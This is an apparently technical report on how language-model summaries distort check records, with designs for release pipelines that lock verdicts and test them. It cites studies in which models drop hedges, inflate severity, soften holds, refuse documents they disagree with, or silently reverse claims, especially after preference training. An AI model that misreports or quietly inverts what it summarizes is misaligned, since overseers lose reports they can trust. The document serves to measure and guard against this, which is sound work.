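### Lost exceptions and dropped hedges

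The best evidence that summaries drop qualifications comes from research on science summaries. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It looked for conclusions that left out whom or how many a result applied to, changed the result from past to present tense, or turned it into a recommendation.

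For example, one trial found that either of two once-weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary generated by LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group, omitting the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When asked simply to summarize them, ChatGPT-4o included one in 65 summaries and LLaMA 3.3 70B in 89, but Claude 2 in only 19. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by medical experts. These models are now old, and their results varied too much to predict how a current model would do.

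Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how certainty changed when five models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model judged which version sounded more certain. In one case, a radiologist had listed chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on a scan, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the feature to the disease.

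Plain paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. Most models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it, though Llama 3.3 70B lowered it more often in radiology. Larger models didn't solve the problem, as Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of the radiology sentences, about the same share as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

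These changes can build up when a model repeatedly rewrites its own text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Similar changes may build up in a pipeline where one model summarizes the scan, another edits the summary and a third condenses it for management, though Belem and colleagues didn't test chains of different models.

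The rates were much lower for whole documents, where the models changed the certainty of 2% to 5% of sentences in radiology reports and 15% to 25% of claims in academic abstracts. Like a check record, a radiology report lists observations about one case, so its rate is probably the better guide for scan results. However, Belem and colleagues validated their measure against human judgement only for single sentences.

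### Raised severity

There is less evidence on inflated severity. The most detailed study is *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026), which uses 240 reports from a bug bounty platform, where outside researchers earn rewards for finding vulnerabilities. The researcher and the software's maker had agreed on a severity score for each report under CVSS, a standard that uses eight properties of a flaw to calculate a score from 0 to 10. Eight models then scored the reports under various prompts.

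The best combination of model and prompt assigned the right severity level to half of the reports. Answering "medium" every time would have been right for 39%. Every combination overestimated the severity of at least 45% of the reports, and the worst did so for 91%. When the prompt included an example, no model correctly labeled more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

Feng and colleagues examined four reports closely and found three mistakes behind the high scores:

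- **Treating possible harm as actual harm.** One flaw let an attacker overwrite files but disclosed no data. The report mentioned what an attacker might do next, and every model that gave a usable rating scored the loss of confidentiality as high.
- **Confusing the amount of damage with its reach.** CVSS has a separate property for flaws that cross from one security authority to another. Models often marked it as present just because the damage was severe.
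- **Assuming the worst when information is missing.** Models noted that a report was incomplete and then gave it a higher score.

The last mistake suggests why low severity is so hard to recognize. A low score requires evidence that nothing worse can happen, which reports seldom contain, while one plausible attack is enough to justify a high score.

Most of the tested models are old. In a small follow-up with four reports, Claude Opus 5.5 still inferred an account takeover that the reporter had never claimed. But the correct scores are uncertain, since the platform and the US National Vulnerability Database disagreed on three of the four reports. *From Description to Score* (2025) tested newer models, including GPT-5, on short descriptions of vulnerabilities, but its main findings concern how often the models were right, not whether their wrong scores tended to be too high.

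Feng and colleagues tested models that assign a severity themselves. In the release pipeline, the model that summarizes version 4.2 is given the severity, so it should make fewer such errors. It could still make the first mistake in its wording, by describing what an attacker might eventually do as if the scanner had found it.

Models thus tend to overstate success when they report on their own work and to overstate severity when they report vulnerabilities in other people's work. Telling them to be more or less cautious could correct one error and worsen the other.

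### When a summary reverses its source

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models summarize a document less faithfully when they disagree with it. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words. The two documents in a pair had the same structure and style, and each presented its main claim as the conclusion of a large study, but only one of the claims matched what models generally accept as true, while the other contradicted it. The topics included health misinformation, social bias, false facts and wrong mathematics.

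A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate, visible disclaimer. The main measure compares the two versions:

faithfulness gap = share faithful when the model agrees − share faithful when it disagrees

A gap of zero means the model's own view makes no difference. Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 checkpoints (models or saved stages of a model's training) from eight model families. When asked directly for a summary, all 22 had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Bigger models usually had larger gaps. In Llama 3.1, the gap rose from 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters to 26.1 with 70 billion.

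Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, faithfully summarizing 99% of the documents it agreed with but only 67% of those it disagreed with. On safety topics, however, its most common failure was refusing to write the summary, which a reader would notice. It refused for 46.6% of the documents it disagreed with and reversed the claim without warning in only 1.3%.

#### Reasoning before summarizing

Asking a model to reason first often made the problem worse. The gap for the larger Llama model grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized only 10% of the documents it disagreed with, often because it described them as satire or a thought experiment. Its gap barely changed, at 32.1 points, only because it also treated the true documents as doubtful and summarized 42% of them faithfully. Tracking only the gap would have missed this drop in faithfulness.

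Reading the model's reasoning might not have exposed the problem either. Claude typically reasoned that the source was misinformation and then declined to report its claim, which looks responsible. GPT-4o's unfaithful summaries usually followed reasoning that never addressed whether the claim was true. In smaller models, reasoning tended to produce hedges and disclaimers instead.

#### The effect of preference training

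Developers usually train a model on example answers first and then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Zahraei and colleagues compared Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, before and after this preference training. Its overall gap rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points. On safety topics, its summaries of documents it disagreed with changed as follows:

| Summary | Before preference training | After preference training |
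|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90.9% | 36.3% |
| Weakened the claim with a hedge | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Reversed the claim without saying so | 6.2% | 46.9% |

Hedging was never common in these figures and increased slightly, which doesn't fit the shift from visible hedging to silent inversion that Zahraei and colleagues describe. The rise in reversed summaries accounts for about three quarters of the drop in faithful ones. A reversed claim is harder to catch than a hedge because it gives the reader no reason to look up the source.

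#### What carries over to check records

These documents made contested or plainly false claims, and none of them was a check record. A hold on version 4.2 contains nothing that safety training teaches a model to resist, so the 46.9% rate can't be used to estimate how often a model would report a hold as a pass.

Models rarely reversed a claim, even when summarizing real documents on sensitive topics. When seven models were asked directly to summarize 328 social media posts containing health misinformation, 37% to 46% of the summaries were unfaithful. Most of these hedged the post's claim, and only 2 of all 4,592 responses, with and without reasoning, reversed it. The posts made their claims less forcefully than the constructed documents did, which may explain the difference.

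The role of disagreement probably does carry over. The gap was smaller for false facts and wrong mathematics, and it almost vanished on subjective questions where models hold no firm view. A reviewing model may therefore be least reliable when it is confident that the scanner is wrong. Sometimes the model will be right, but the flaw in the Android audio driver also looked like a false alarm to anyone who read the code quickly, and findings like that are the most important ones to preserve in a summary.

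Asking the model to copy the text isn't a dependable safeguard. When models were asked to reproduce a document's conclusion almost word for word, most open models did better, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap grew to 45.4 points.

### Which causes have been tested

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for these distortions: training that rewards pleasing answers, the model's prior beliefs, the need to shorten the text, and the wording of the request.

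Training is the best-supported remedy for contested claims. Zahraei and colleagues repeated a smaller model's preference training with pairs changed to favor faithful summaries of disagreeable documents, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Removing the safety examples from the training data had less effect. It lowered the overall gap from 21.8 to 20.2 points, although faithfulness on safety topics rose by 7.5 points.

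It is still a hypothesis that training causes models to drop hedges and exceptions. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones. Belem and colleagues consider the same idea but point out that earlier experiments supporting it tested question answering, not rewriting. The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* reports that models also adapt summaries to the user's beliefs, but gives no figures.

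A model's prior beliefs seem to affect some distortions and not others. They clearly affect whether it reports a contested claim faithfully. But when Belem and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with each scientific claim, the answers had no meaningful relation to how the models changed the claim's certainty. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises the possibility that models overgeneralize because they find broad claims too credible.

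Shortening explains only part of the problem. The certainty of a claim often changed even when a model was paraphrasing one sentence, and it still changed when Belem and colleagues compared versions of equal length.

The request can have a very large effect on whether a report's conclusion is correct. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) had a model write 480 reports on fixed sets of statistics, 30 for each combination of request and data. In the confounded data, another factor explained the apparent effect. The table shows how often a judging model found the report's conclusion wrong.

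| Request | Real effect | Confounded | Clearly no effect | Too little data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Be completely honest | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Search for positive signs | 3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Look only for weaknesses | 97% | 0% | 7% | 70% |

The model was never asked for a false statement, but it dismissed a real effect when told to look only for weaknesses. When told to search for positive signs in a study that was too small, it usually treated the inconclusive result as good evidence of no effect rather than inventing one. A summary would make a similar mistake if it reported the 26 unread files as clean.

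Tone was easier to change than conclusions. Asking for a report to look only for weaknesses changed the tone of at least 83% of reports on every kind of data, including the confounded data, where the conclusions stayed correct.

The experiment resembles a manager's request for a "reassuring update" or an "urgent warning", but it tested neither and used invented statistics instead of check records. Distortion can also occur without pressure from the prompt, as it did when the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested made false claims.

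General instructions to be accurate can make summaries less accurate. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of an overgeneralized conclusion roughly doubled. Belem and colleagues had more success with specific instructions, including one to preserve certainty, but about 40% of the rewritten sentences still changed.

Setting the temperature to zero reduced overgeneralization in one of the two studies and increased changes in certainty in the other. The studies measured different things in different models, so a team can't assume that lowering the temperature makes summaries more faithful.

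### When rewording helps the reader

A summary can depart from its source without being faulty. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch replies to Peters and Chin-Yee that they measured looser wording, not whether readers were misled about the evidence. He argues that whether looser wording matters depends on what the summary is for. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that broad statements can make science easier to understand, and that the public often wants to know what a result means now.

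Counting every change of tense as an error is arguably too strict. A release manager may learn more from "an attacker could make the server run commands" than from "command injection", and a summary that kept every term and number from the record would defeat its purpose.

Plain language doesn't require a change in certainty. When Belem and colleagues asked models to simplify radiology sentences for patients, four of the five models changed the certainty less often than when they paraphrased. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, changed it in 12.5% of the simplified sentences and 25.8% of the paraphrased ones.

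A workable rule for an oversight pipeline is that the model may reword a finding only if the new wording wouldn't change what the reader does. The model can replace technical terms, explain a finding and leave out details that affect no decision. It shouldn't change the verdict, the severity, what the check covered, whether it ran, or how certain the result is. So it shouldn't summarize a hold as "the team should plan a fix", because the team could read that as permission to continue.

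The summary can still include a model assessment that differs from the scanner's, as long as it does so openly. Zahraei and colleagues count a summary as faithful if it reports the source's claim and adds the model's differing assessment separately. For version 4.2, a faithful summary might read: "The scanner rates the export flaw high, and the release is on hold. The reviewing model assessed the flaw as reachable only by signed-in staff, but nobody has tested this."

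## Writing reports in which the verdict cannot drift

A pipeline can keep a model from misreporting a hold by having code write the hold, or by letting the model write the whole report and checking the text before anyone reads it. The table lists five ways to construct the report, starting with the one that gives the model the least freedom. The last two both let the model write freely but differ in how much the pipeline checks afterwards.

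| Construction | What it ensures | What it costs | Error it can let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template, no model | The report contains the fields the template prints | Stiff text that explains only what its author foresaw | The template has no line for unread files |
| Code inserts verdict, severity and counts around the model's words | Those values match the check record | Someone must decide which fields to lock | The model's words make the hold sound like a formality |
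| Model selects numbered findings, code quotes them | Every finding shown is real and unaltered | No sentence can combine several findings | The model doesn't select the serious finding |
| Free text must contain the decision word | The word appears | Some rejected reports | The word appears in a reassuring paragraph |
| Free text, then read-back by a separate reader | The reader could recover the listed facts | A second reading, and more rejected reports | Misleading tone, or a fact nobody asked about |

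### Templates without a model

A short program can turn the check record for version 4.2 into "HOLD. 3 findings: 1 high, 2 medium." Handschuh and colleagues prefer such templates when the audience and wording are known in advance. If the template has no line for the 26 unread files, every report will omit them, but correcting the template once fixes all later reports.

Code has to hold the template, because a model might change the fixed parts. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2026) asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to complete an employment contract with prescribed wording. Only one of five contracts followed the instructions, although none contained an invented fact.

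### Code inserts the values

In a sample program by Handschuh and colleagues, a university tells an applicant the application fee. The model writes the words before and after the amount without seeing it, and code inserts "CHF 250" between them. The program rejects the model's words if they contain a digit, so that no invented number can appear beside the real one.

Hiding the verdict in the same way would work less well, because the model might write "Good news about version 4.2" in front of a hold. It is safer for code to write whole sentences about the verdict and leave only the explanation to the model. A report on version 4.2 might then look like this:

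| Part | Written by | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Code | Version 4.2: HOLD. Rule: any high-severity finding. |
| Count and scope | Code | 3 findings in the 412 files read, of 438: 1 high, 2 medium. 26 files undecided. |
| Checks not run | Code | Third-party libraries: not checked. |
| Main finding | Code | High: command injection, export.py, line 88. |
| Explanation | Model | "The export feature passes the name of an uploaded file to a system command, so an attacker could hide a command in that name. Holds like this are routine, and the team can expect to clear it soon." |

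Every locked field is correct, but the last sentence still softens the hold. The digit test doesn't catch it, nor would it catch "all three findings are harmless". The company can reduce the problem by asking the model only what the finding means, limiting the answer to two sentences, and placing it below the verdict. Forbidding words such as "routine" would help a little, but a model can reassure readers in many other ways.

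The figures for this construction come from a generator of civil-protection alerts entered in Hack Apertus, a Swiss hackathon series for teams building on the open model Apertus. Code built each alert, locked the official term for the hazard, and left slots for the model to fill. The table shows how many of 120 alerts contained that term and all the facts word for word.

| Model | Filled slots | Free translation |
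|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 8 billion parameters | 99% | 45% |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 98% | 71% |

With free translation, the much larger model closed only about half the gap. The 45% may understate how many alerts were correct, because a word-for-word test also rejects correct synonyms. The model was also given the facts here and code checked them afterwards, which is a weaker safeguard than hiding them from the model. Handschuh and colleagues took these numbers, like all their hackathon figures, from the teams' own result files and did not rerun the tests.

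### Locking whole claims instead of single numbers

A correct number can still mislead if the sentence around it omits a needed qualification. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) gives an example from brain scans. In one dataset, 10,041 connections differed between obese and normal-weight participants. After adjustment for body mass index, the measure that defined the two groups, only 8 remained. A template could print 10,041 accurately and leave readers with the wrong conclusion.

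They therefore lock complete claims. Before the model writes anything, a program fixes each claim's source, numbers, direction and strongest permitted wording. Flagging a claim as risky can only lower its permitted strength. Code then prints the numbers, and the model writes the connecting text. They compared this approach with a template in which the model chose the values for the slots, and with five methods that leave the writing to the model, two of which appear below.

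| Method | Same numbers across repeated runs | Strong claims without a hedge, per report | Direction of result reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 32.3% | 2.95 | 12.0% |
| Free text, then a model checks and rewrites it | 15.2% | 2.75 | 10.1% |
| Template with slots the model fills | 61.1% | 2.25 | 14.3% |
| Locked claims | 98.5% | 0.75 | 0% |

The first two columns come from the brain-scan reports and the last from summaries of clinical trials, where people read 120 reports per method. (The percentages leave out reports with no clear direction.)

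The 98.5% is unsurprising because code prints most of the numbers, and it would repeat a wrong number in the record just as reliably. The reversals are more informative. The slot template produced 17 reversed results and free text produced 14, so slots alone did not protect against reversals. Even with locked claims, the connecting text in many reports contained an overly strong sentence, the same weakness as in the last row of the version 4.2 report.

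A check record should lock two fields together when one qualifies the other. For example, "3 findings" should never appear without "in the 412 files read, of 438".

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) describes an earlier form of the same idea, in which the model writes references to data fields and a program replaces them with the values. This keeps the values exact, but the model still chooses which fields to mention.

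### The model selects and code quotes

When a report can't include everything, the model can choose what to show without writing any of it. In the version by Handschuh and colleagues, a program splits the source into numbered passages. The model returns only the numbers of the passages to include, and code prints those passages word for word. The code refuses any number that matches no passage and gives a reason, so the model can't invent a finding.

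The model can still leave a finding out. Suppose the company asks it which findings the release manager should see, and it returns the test password and the unchecked file path. Both appear exactly as recorded, but the command injection is missing. Handschuh and colleagues regard a bad choice as an error of relevance, not truth, which a person can spot by reading the source's own words. That holds when the model picks an irrelevant passage, but when it omits a relevant one, the manager has no text in which to spot the error.

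There is some evidence that people are poor at noticing such gaps. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who read a model's reasoning about moral questions detected omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented content. Models also leave things out. In a hackathon entry that anonymises court decisions, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus missed almost a quarter of what it should have selected across 537 decisions, and the 70-billion-parameter version missed about a tenth. Another entry, which traces a company's ultimate owners, got all 14 of its cases right but had no separate test set.

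The remedy is to have code always print every high-severity finding, every undecided file and every check that didn't run. The model chooses only which of the remaining findings to include, and code adds a line such as "2 of 3 findings shown" with a link to the full list.

A looser arrangement lets the model write its own claims and attach a verbatim quotation to each one. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with fourteen models answering 222 medical questions from clinical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Searching the same guidelines for better quotations raised that figure to 85.1%, so most of the other claims were supportable. But a reader who relied on the original quotations would have accepted details they didn't contain.

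### Free text with a required decision word

The simplest check on free text is to search it for the decision. Handschuh and colleagues accept a reply only if it contains the word the rules produced, but they note that their test matches those letters anywhere in the text, so "not admitted" passes when the decision is "admitted".

The company's verdicts are just as unsuitable. "Password" contains "pass", so a report on a release that passed would satisfy the test merely by mentioning a password. "Threshold" likewise contains "hold". Searching for whole words fixes both problems, but the test would still accept "The hold on version 4.2 is no longer necessary" as reporting a hold.

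Handschuh and colleagues suggest that where one decision word contains another, the model should also return the decision in a separate field, which a program can compare exactly. This comparison catches a wrong decision in the field, but not a paragraph that argues against the decision. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found such contradictions when models judged whether code met its requirements. GPT-4o usually rejected code while describing it favourably, whereas Gemini and the open models tended to accept code while describing faults in it. A report that followed GPT-4o's pattern would contain the word "hold" but give the release manager reasons to ignore it.

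Requiring more phrases has the same limit. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a check that rates a privacy policy complete if it contains six required disclosure phrases. The result is repeatable and anyone can inspect the rule, but a policy could contain all six phrases and still deny what they disclose.

### Free text with read-back

Read-back tests whether the facts survived the writing:

1. The model writes the report.
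2. A separate reader, who sees only the report, fills in a form with the verdict, the counts and the scope.
3. A program compares the form with the check record.
4. If they differ, the pipeline requests a new report. After repeated failures, it sends the fixed template instead.

The first summary of version 4.2, the one that advised the team to "plan a fix", would fail at the third step.

| Question | Check record | Reader's answer from the summary | Match |
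|---|---|---|---|
| What is the verdict? | Hold | Not stated | No |
| How many findings, and how severe? | 1 high, 2 medium | 3, most of them moderate | No |
| How many files did the scanner read? | 412 of 438 | Not stated | No |
| What is the main finding? | Command injection, export.py | Possible command injection, export feature | Partly |

The form has to allow "not stated" as an answer. Otherwise the reader may guess, and a lucky guess would hide the omission.

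In one hackathon entry, a second reader with 70 billion parameters cut the number of instructions with a changed meaning from about 96 to about 4 out of 2,078 (4.6% to 0.2%). The 0.2% is a fair estimate only if someone other than the second reader looked for the remaining changes. Handschuh and colleagues have not built a second reader into their own engine, but they advise using a different model, or at least a different prompt, for the reader because otherwise it may repeat the writer's misreading.

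The reader can also be a program. For *Simulate, record, verify*, Eum, Sun and Park (2026) produced 891,156 questions and answers per language about simulated tongue movements. Code wrote each one from a template, a model reworded it, and a checker used a list of permitted expressions to recover the facts from the new wording. In English, 87.2% of the reworded texts passed the first time. About 8% still failed after two more attempts, and those kept the template's wording. The checker caught more than 96.9% of the errors that the researchers deliberately inserted.

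A list of permitted expressions is practical for check records too, since they use few verdicts and severities. Eum and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to set up their system for Spanish. However, the checker may reject a correct report because of unusual wording.

The second model should only accept or reject the report, not improve it. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, having a model check and rewrite its draft gave the least stable numbers, because the rewriting added new content. It also took 295 seconds per report, compared with 77 for locked claims, and used almost four times as much text.

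Even a good read-back misses tone. It would return the right verdict and severity for "Version 4.2 is on hold because of one high-severity finding, but holds like this are usually a formality", even though the second half plays down the hold. The company could catch some of these cases by adding the question "What should the release manager do now?", but it can't write a question for every misleading impression.

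### Showing that the model disagrees

If the reviewing model thinks the hold is wrong, the report needs a separate place for that disagreement. Otherwise, it can blend into the verdict, as in "high, but probably medium".

Handschuh and colleagues' arrangement suits cases that rules leave open. They send the case to a person with the model's assessment attached as a note, which decides nothing. If the call to the model failed, the note records that. The same layout works for a hold that a rule has already set. The details of the evidence here are invented.

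| Field | Text | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | HOLD, set by the scanner. Rule: any high-severity finding. | Code |
| Label | Reviewing model's note. It does not change the verdict. | Code |
| Position | Disagrees with the hold. | Model, from a fixed list |
| Reason | Only signed-in staff can reach the export feature. | Model |
| Evidence | Login check in routes.py, line 31. | Model; code confirms that the line exists |
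| Still untested | Whether the server refuses a request without a login. | Model |

If the model gives no evidence, code prints "none given". The last field turns the model's opinion into something a developer can test. In *Critical or Compliant?*, participants' trust in a model's reasoning depended more on whether they agreed with its verdict than on whether they had found an error in the reasoning. A manager eager to ship may likewise accept the note without checking it, so the company should still require the test before anyone lifts the hold.

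Keeping these notes with their outcomes also lets the company turn an objection into a rule if developers repeatedly confirm it.

### Checks that change nothing

A read-back that logs a mismatch and then sends the report anyway is a decorative check. Handschuh and colleagues give other examples, such as a test of whether quotations are genuine that produces a result no rule uses. These checks are easy to overlook in a design review because they look like evidence.

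A check can also be connected to the outcome and still be unable to stop anything. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate that passed a build in 48 seconds after running neither of its two false-alarm checks and only six of its eight consistency checks, because one database had not been set up. The gate counted violations only among checks that had produced a result, so a check that did not run could not block the build. This went on for about two weeks.

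The repair added a third result, "unable to determine", which fails the build, and a comparison between the number of checks that ran and the number that should have run. The next build failed. Jeon also recommends testing every gate with an input on which every case fails, because one on which every case passes can't reveal this fault.

Tracing which step reads each field, as for the authority table, reveals checks that nothing uses. But a step may read a field without using it, so the company should also alter the checks and see whether the outcome changes. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018) applies this approach to software tests, looking for pieces of code that the tests run but whose contents a developer could delete without causing any test to fail.

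For the release pipeline, the procedure would be:

1. Take a release that passes every check.
2. Force one check to report a failure, and run the whole pipeline, including the deployment script.
3. Repeat the run with that check timing out.
4. Do the same for each of the other checks.

If the release still goes out after a forced failure, the check has no effect. After a timeout, the release may go out only if the company has chosen to carry on without that check. The starting release has to pass every check, because a hold from one would hide that another has no effect. To test the read-back, the team should replace the finished report for a held release with one whose verdict is "pass" and see whether the altered report reaches the manager.

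Some checks only provide background, and that is fine as long as the report labels them "for information".

### When a free summary is worth its risk

Free text can explain how three findings share a cause or connect quoted passages into an argument, which locked fields and quotations can't do alone. Strong models make few factual errors when they explain a single piece of code. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers read 210 explanations by GPT-5.4 and rated 205 and 209 fully correct. For a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, they rated only 122 and 138 fully correct. These ratings don't cover what the explanations left out.

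The risk is therefore lowest when a strong model explains one finding to someone who will look at the evidence anyway. A developer who has to repair export.py will open the file, so an imprecise sentence delays the repair by only a few minutes. The risk is also acceptable when no decision depends on the text, as in a monthly overview of common faults.

The release manager, by contrast, may read only the report before shipping, so code should write the verdict, the serious findings and the gaps in the scan. Any free text should go below these, and only after passing a read-back. If the model is too weak or too slow for this, the company loses little by sending the template alone.

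## Testing whether summaries stay faithful to the verdicts

Read-back stops individual faulty reports, but it doesn't measure how often a pipeline writes them or which findings they misreport most often. To measure that, a team needs to test the pipeline on prepared check records for which it already knows the right answer to every question. The design comes from software engineering, where programmers plant known faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applied it to language models that review AI agents working with patients' health records. Ghafouri took runs that had passed two checkers, made 416 copies with one clinical error each, such as a dose ten times too high, and compared how often the models flagged the copies and the originals. To test summaries, a team changes a field in the check record instead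 of the agent's run.

### The fields a summary must preserve

The team first writes down which facts a reader must be able to recover from the summary alone.

| Field | Right answer for version 4.2 | Wording that would count as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Hold | "Ready once the team has planned a fix" |
| Rule behind the verdict | Any high-severity finding | "On hold because of 26 unread files" |
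| Severity of the main finding | High | "A moderate issue" |
| Counts | 1 high, 2 medium | "A handful of findings" |
| Scope | 412 of 438 files read | "The scanner read the application" |
| Checks not run | Third-party libraries | No mention of them |
| Certainty | Severity is the rule's default; reachability not assessed | "Anyone can exploit this" |

The summary may leave out everything else, such as the line number in export.py, which doesn't affect the release manager's decision. The team should also settle borderline wordings in advance, such as whether "not ready" counts as a hold. Jeffries listed the permitted and forbidden claims for each case and froze the grading rules before the final experiment, so he couldn't adjust them to fit the answers.

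### The test, step by step

1. Collect check records that cover every verdict and severity.
2. Copy each record and change one field, along with anything that follows from it.
3. Have a program confirm that the two records differ only where they should.
4. Generate several summaries of each record, using the pipeline's own model, prompt and settings.
5. Run read-back on each summary: a reader who hasn't seen the record fills in a form with one question per field, and code compares the answers with the record.
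6. Sort every mismatch into softening, inflation, omission or inversion.

The reader can be a person, a program or a language model. The pairs for the release pipeline might look like this:

| Field under test | First record | Second record | What else has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Hold | Pass | The rule: "any high-severity finding" becomes "any critical finding" |
| Severity | High | Low | The verdict, because nothing now triggers the hold |
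| Count | 3 medium findings | 30 medium findings | The list of findings |
| Library check | Ran, found nothing | Did not run | The reason it did not run |

If the team lowered the severity but left the hold in place, it would be testing how the model handles a contradictory record. To test severity without changing the verdict, the team can add a second high-severity finding to both records, so that both releases stay on hold.

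Each record also needs a copy with a harmless edit, such as a different order of fields. Ghafouri made 60 of these controls. If harmless edits change the summaries as much as real ones do, the pairs don't isolate the effect of the field.

People should check a sample of the pairs too. For *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a benchmark that plants single errors in the work of AI research agents, two annotators verified that each altered version contained the intended error and no other major one. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

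The form should collect values rather than an opinion of the summary, because a program that compares two values will object whenever they differ, whereas a model may not. Ghafouri read 40 explanations in which a model had called a run safe. Nine of them mentioned that a reported value contradicted the patient's record, but the model had not treated this as a reason to object.

A rule-based check can make its own errors if its matching rules are too loose. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, accept a number in a summary if it equals the source's number, lies within 5% of it, follows from the source by arithmetic, or gives the same date in other words. The arithmetic rule is useful for check records, because a summary may say "three findings" where the record lists one high and two medium. The 5% tolerance is dangerous, because a summary claiming that the scanner read all 438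 files would count as correct even if it had read only 420.

### Five measures and a worked example

The team numbers the severity levels, here from 1 for low to 4 for critical, and calculates five figures:

- **Verdict recovery rate:** summaries from which the reader recovers the recorded verdict ÷ all summaries
- **Softening rate:** summaries with a lower severity than the record ÷ all summaries
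- **Inflation rate:** summaries with a higher severity than the record ÷ all summaries
- **Omission rate:** summaries that state no severity ÷ all summaries
- **Mean signed severity shift:** the average of (recovered level − recorded level) over the summaries that state one

The team can calculate the softening, inflation and omission rates for scope, counts and certainty in the same way.

Suppose the team summarizes 200 failing records once each. The severity stays the same in 170 summaries, drops by one level in 24 and rises by one level in 6.

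| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Softening rate | 24 ÷ 200 | 12% |
| Inflation rate | 6 ÷ 200 | 3% |
| Omission rate | 0 ÷ 200 | 0% |
| Mean signed severity shift | (6 − 24) ÷ 200 | −0.09 |

The summaries give the wrong severity in 15% of cases, although the mean shift is only −0.09 on a four-level scale. If 24 summaries had raised the severity instead of 6, the mean shift would be zero and 24% would be wrong.

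In real data too, changes in opposite directions can nearly cancel out in the average. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) tracked how clinicians edited hedges in notes that AI had drafted. Across 62,811 sections, the average shift was 0.02 towards uncertainty, but the edits made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. Belem and colleagues found that when models paraphrased sentences, increases in certainty were 1.4 times as common as decreases. When they told the models to preserve certainty, the two became about equally common. A team that tracked only the average would have thought the problem was solved, but about 40% of the sentences still changed in certainty.

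Omissions can also distort the mean. If 20 of the 24 softened summaries had omitted the severity instead, the softening rate would fall from 12% to 2% and the mean shift would become slightly positive, even though the summaries would be no safer.

Records already rated critical also can't rise in severity. If 80 of the 200 records were critical, only 120 could rise, and the 6 that did would be 5% of those. The team should therefore report every rate separately for each recorded severity. It should also count how many errors cross the threshold for a hold, because a drop from high to medium removes the stated reason for the hold, while a drop from critical to high doesn't.

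With 200 records, the true rate behind the measured 12% could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 17%. Writing five summaries of each record would narrow this range less than summarizing 1,000 different records, because whatever makes a record hard to summarize tends to affect all five summaries. Repeats are mainly useful for checking whether the model fails at random or always on the same records.

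### Comparing failing records with passing ones

A model that reported every release as held would recover the verdict of every failing record. The reviewing models in Ghafouri's study came close to this kind of empty vigilance when they saw only an agent's final answer. They flagged 56% of the correct runs, and flagged faulty runs with the same answer no more often. Ghafouri therefore uses a paired measure, which also works for summaries:

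Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) ÷ n

Here n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ is the number of pairs in which only the failing record's summary reads as a hold, and b₀₁ is the number in which only the passing record's summary does. Δ is 1 if every summary conveys the right verdict and 0 if the summaries don't distinguish failing records from passing ones.

Suppose the team tests 200 pairs, with one summary per record:

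| | Passing record's summary reads as a pass | Passing record's summary reads as a hold |
|---|---|---|
| Failing record's summary reads as a hold | 184 | 3 |
| Failing record's summary reads as a pass | 12 | 1 |

Then Δ is (184 − 1) ÷ 200, or about 0.92. The reader recovers 93.5% of the holds and 98% of the passes, so the summaries seem to convey holds less reliably than passes.

McNemar's test estimates how easily chance could produce this difference. It uses only the pairs in which exactly one of the two summaries is wrong, which here are 12 with a lost hold and 3 with a lost pass. If both errors were equally likely, each of these 15 pairs would be a coin flip. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

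p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) ÷ 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.035

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads in 15 flips. The difference is therefore unlikely to be chance.

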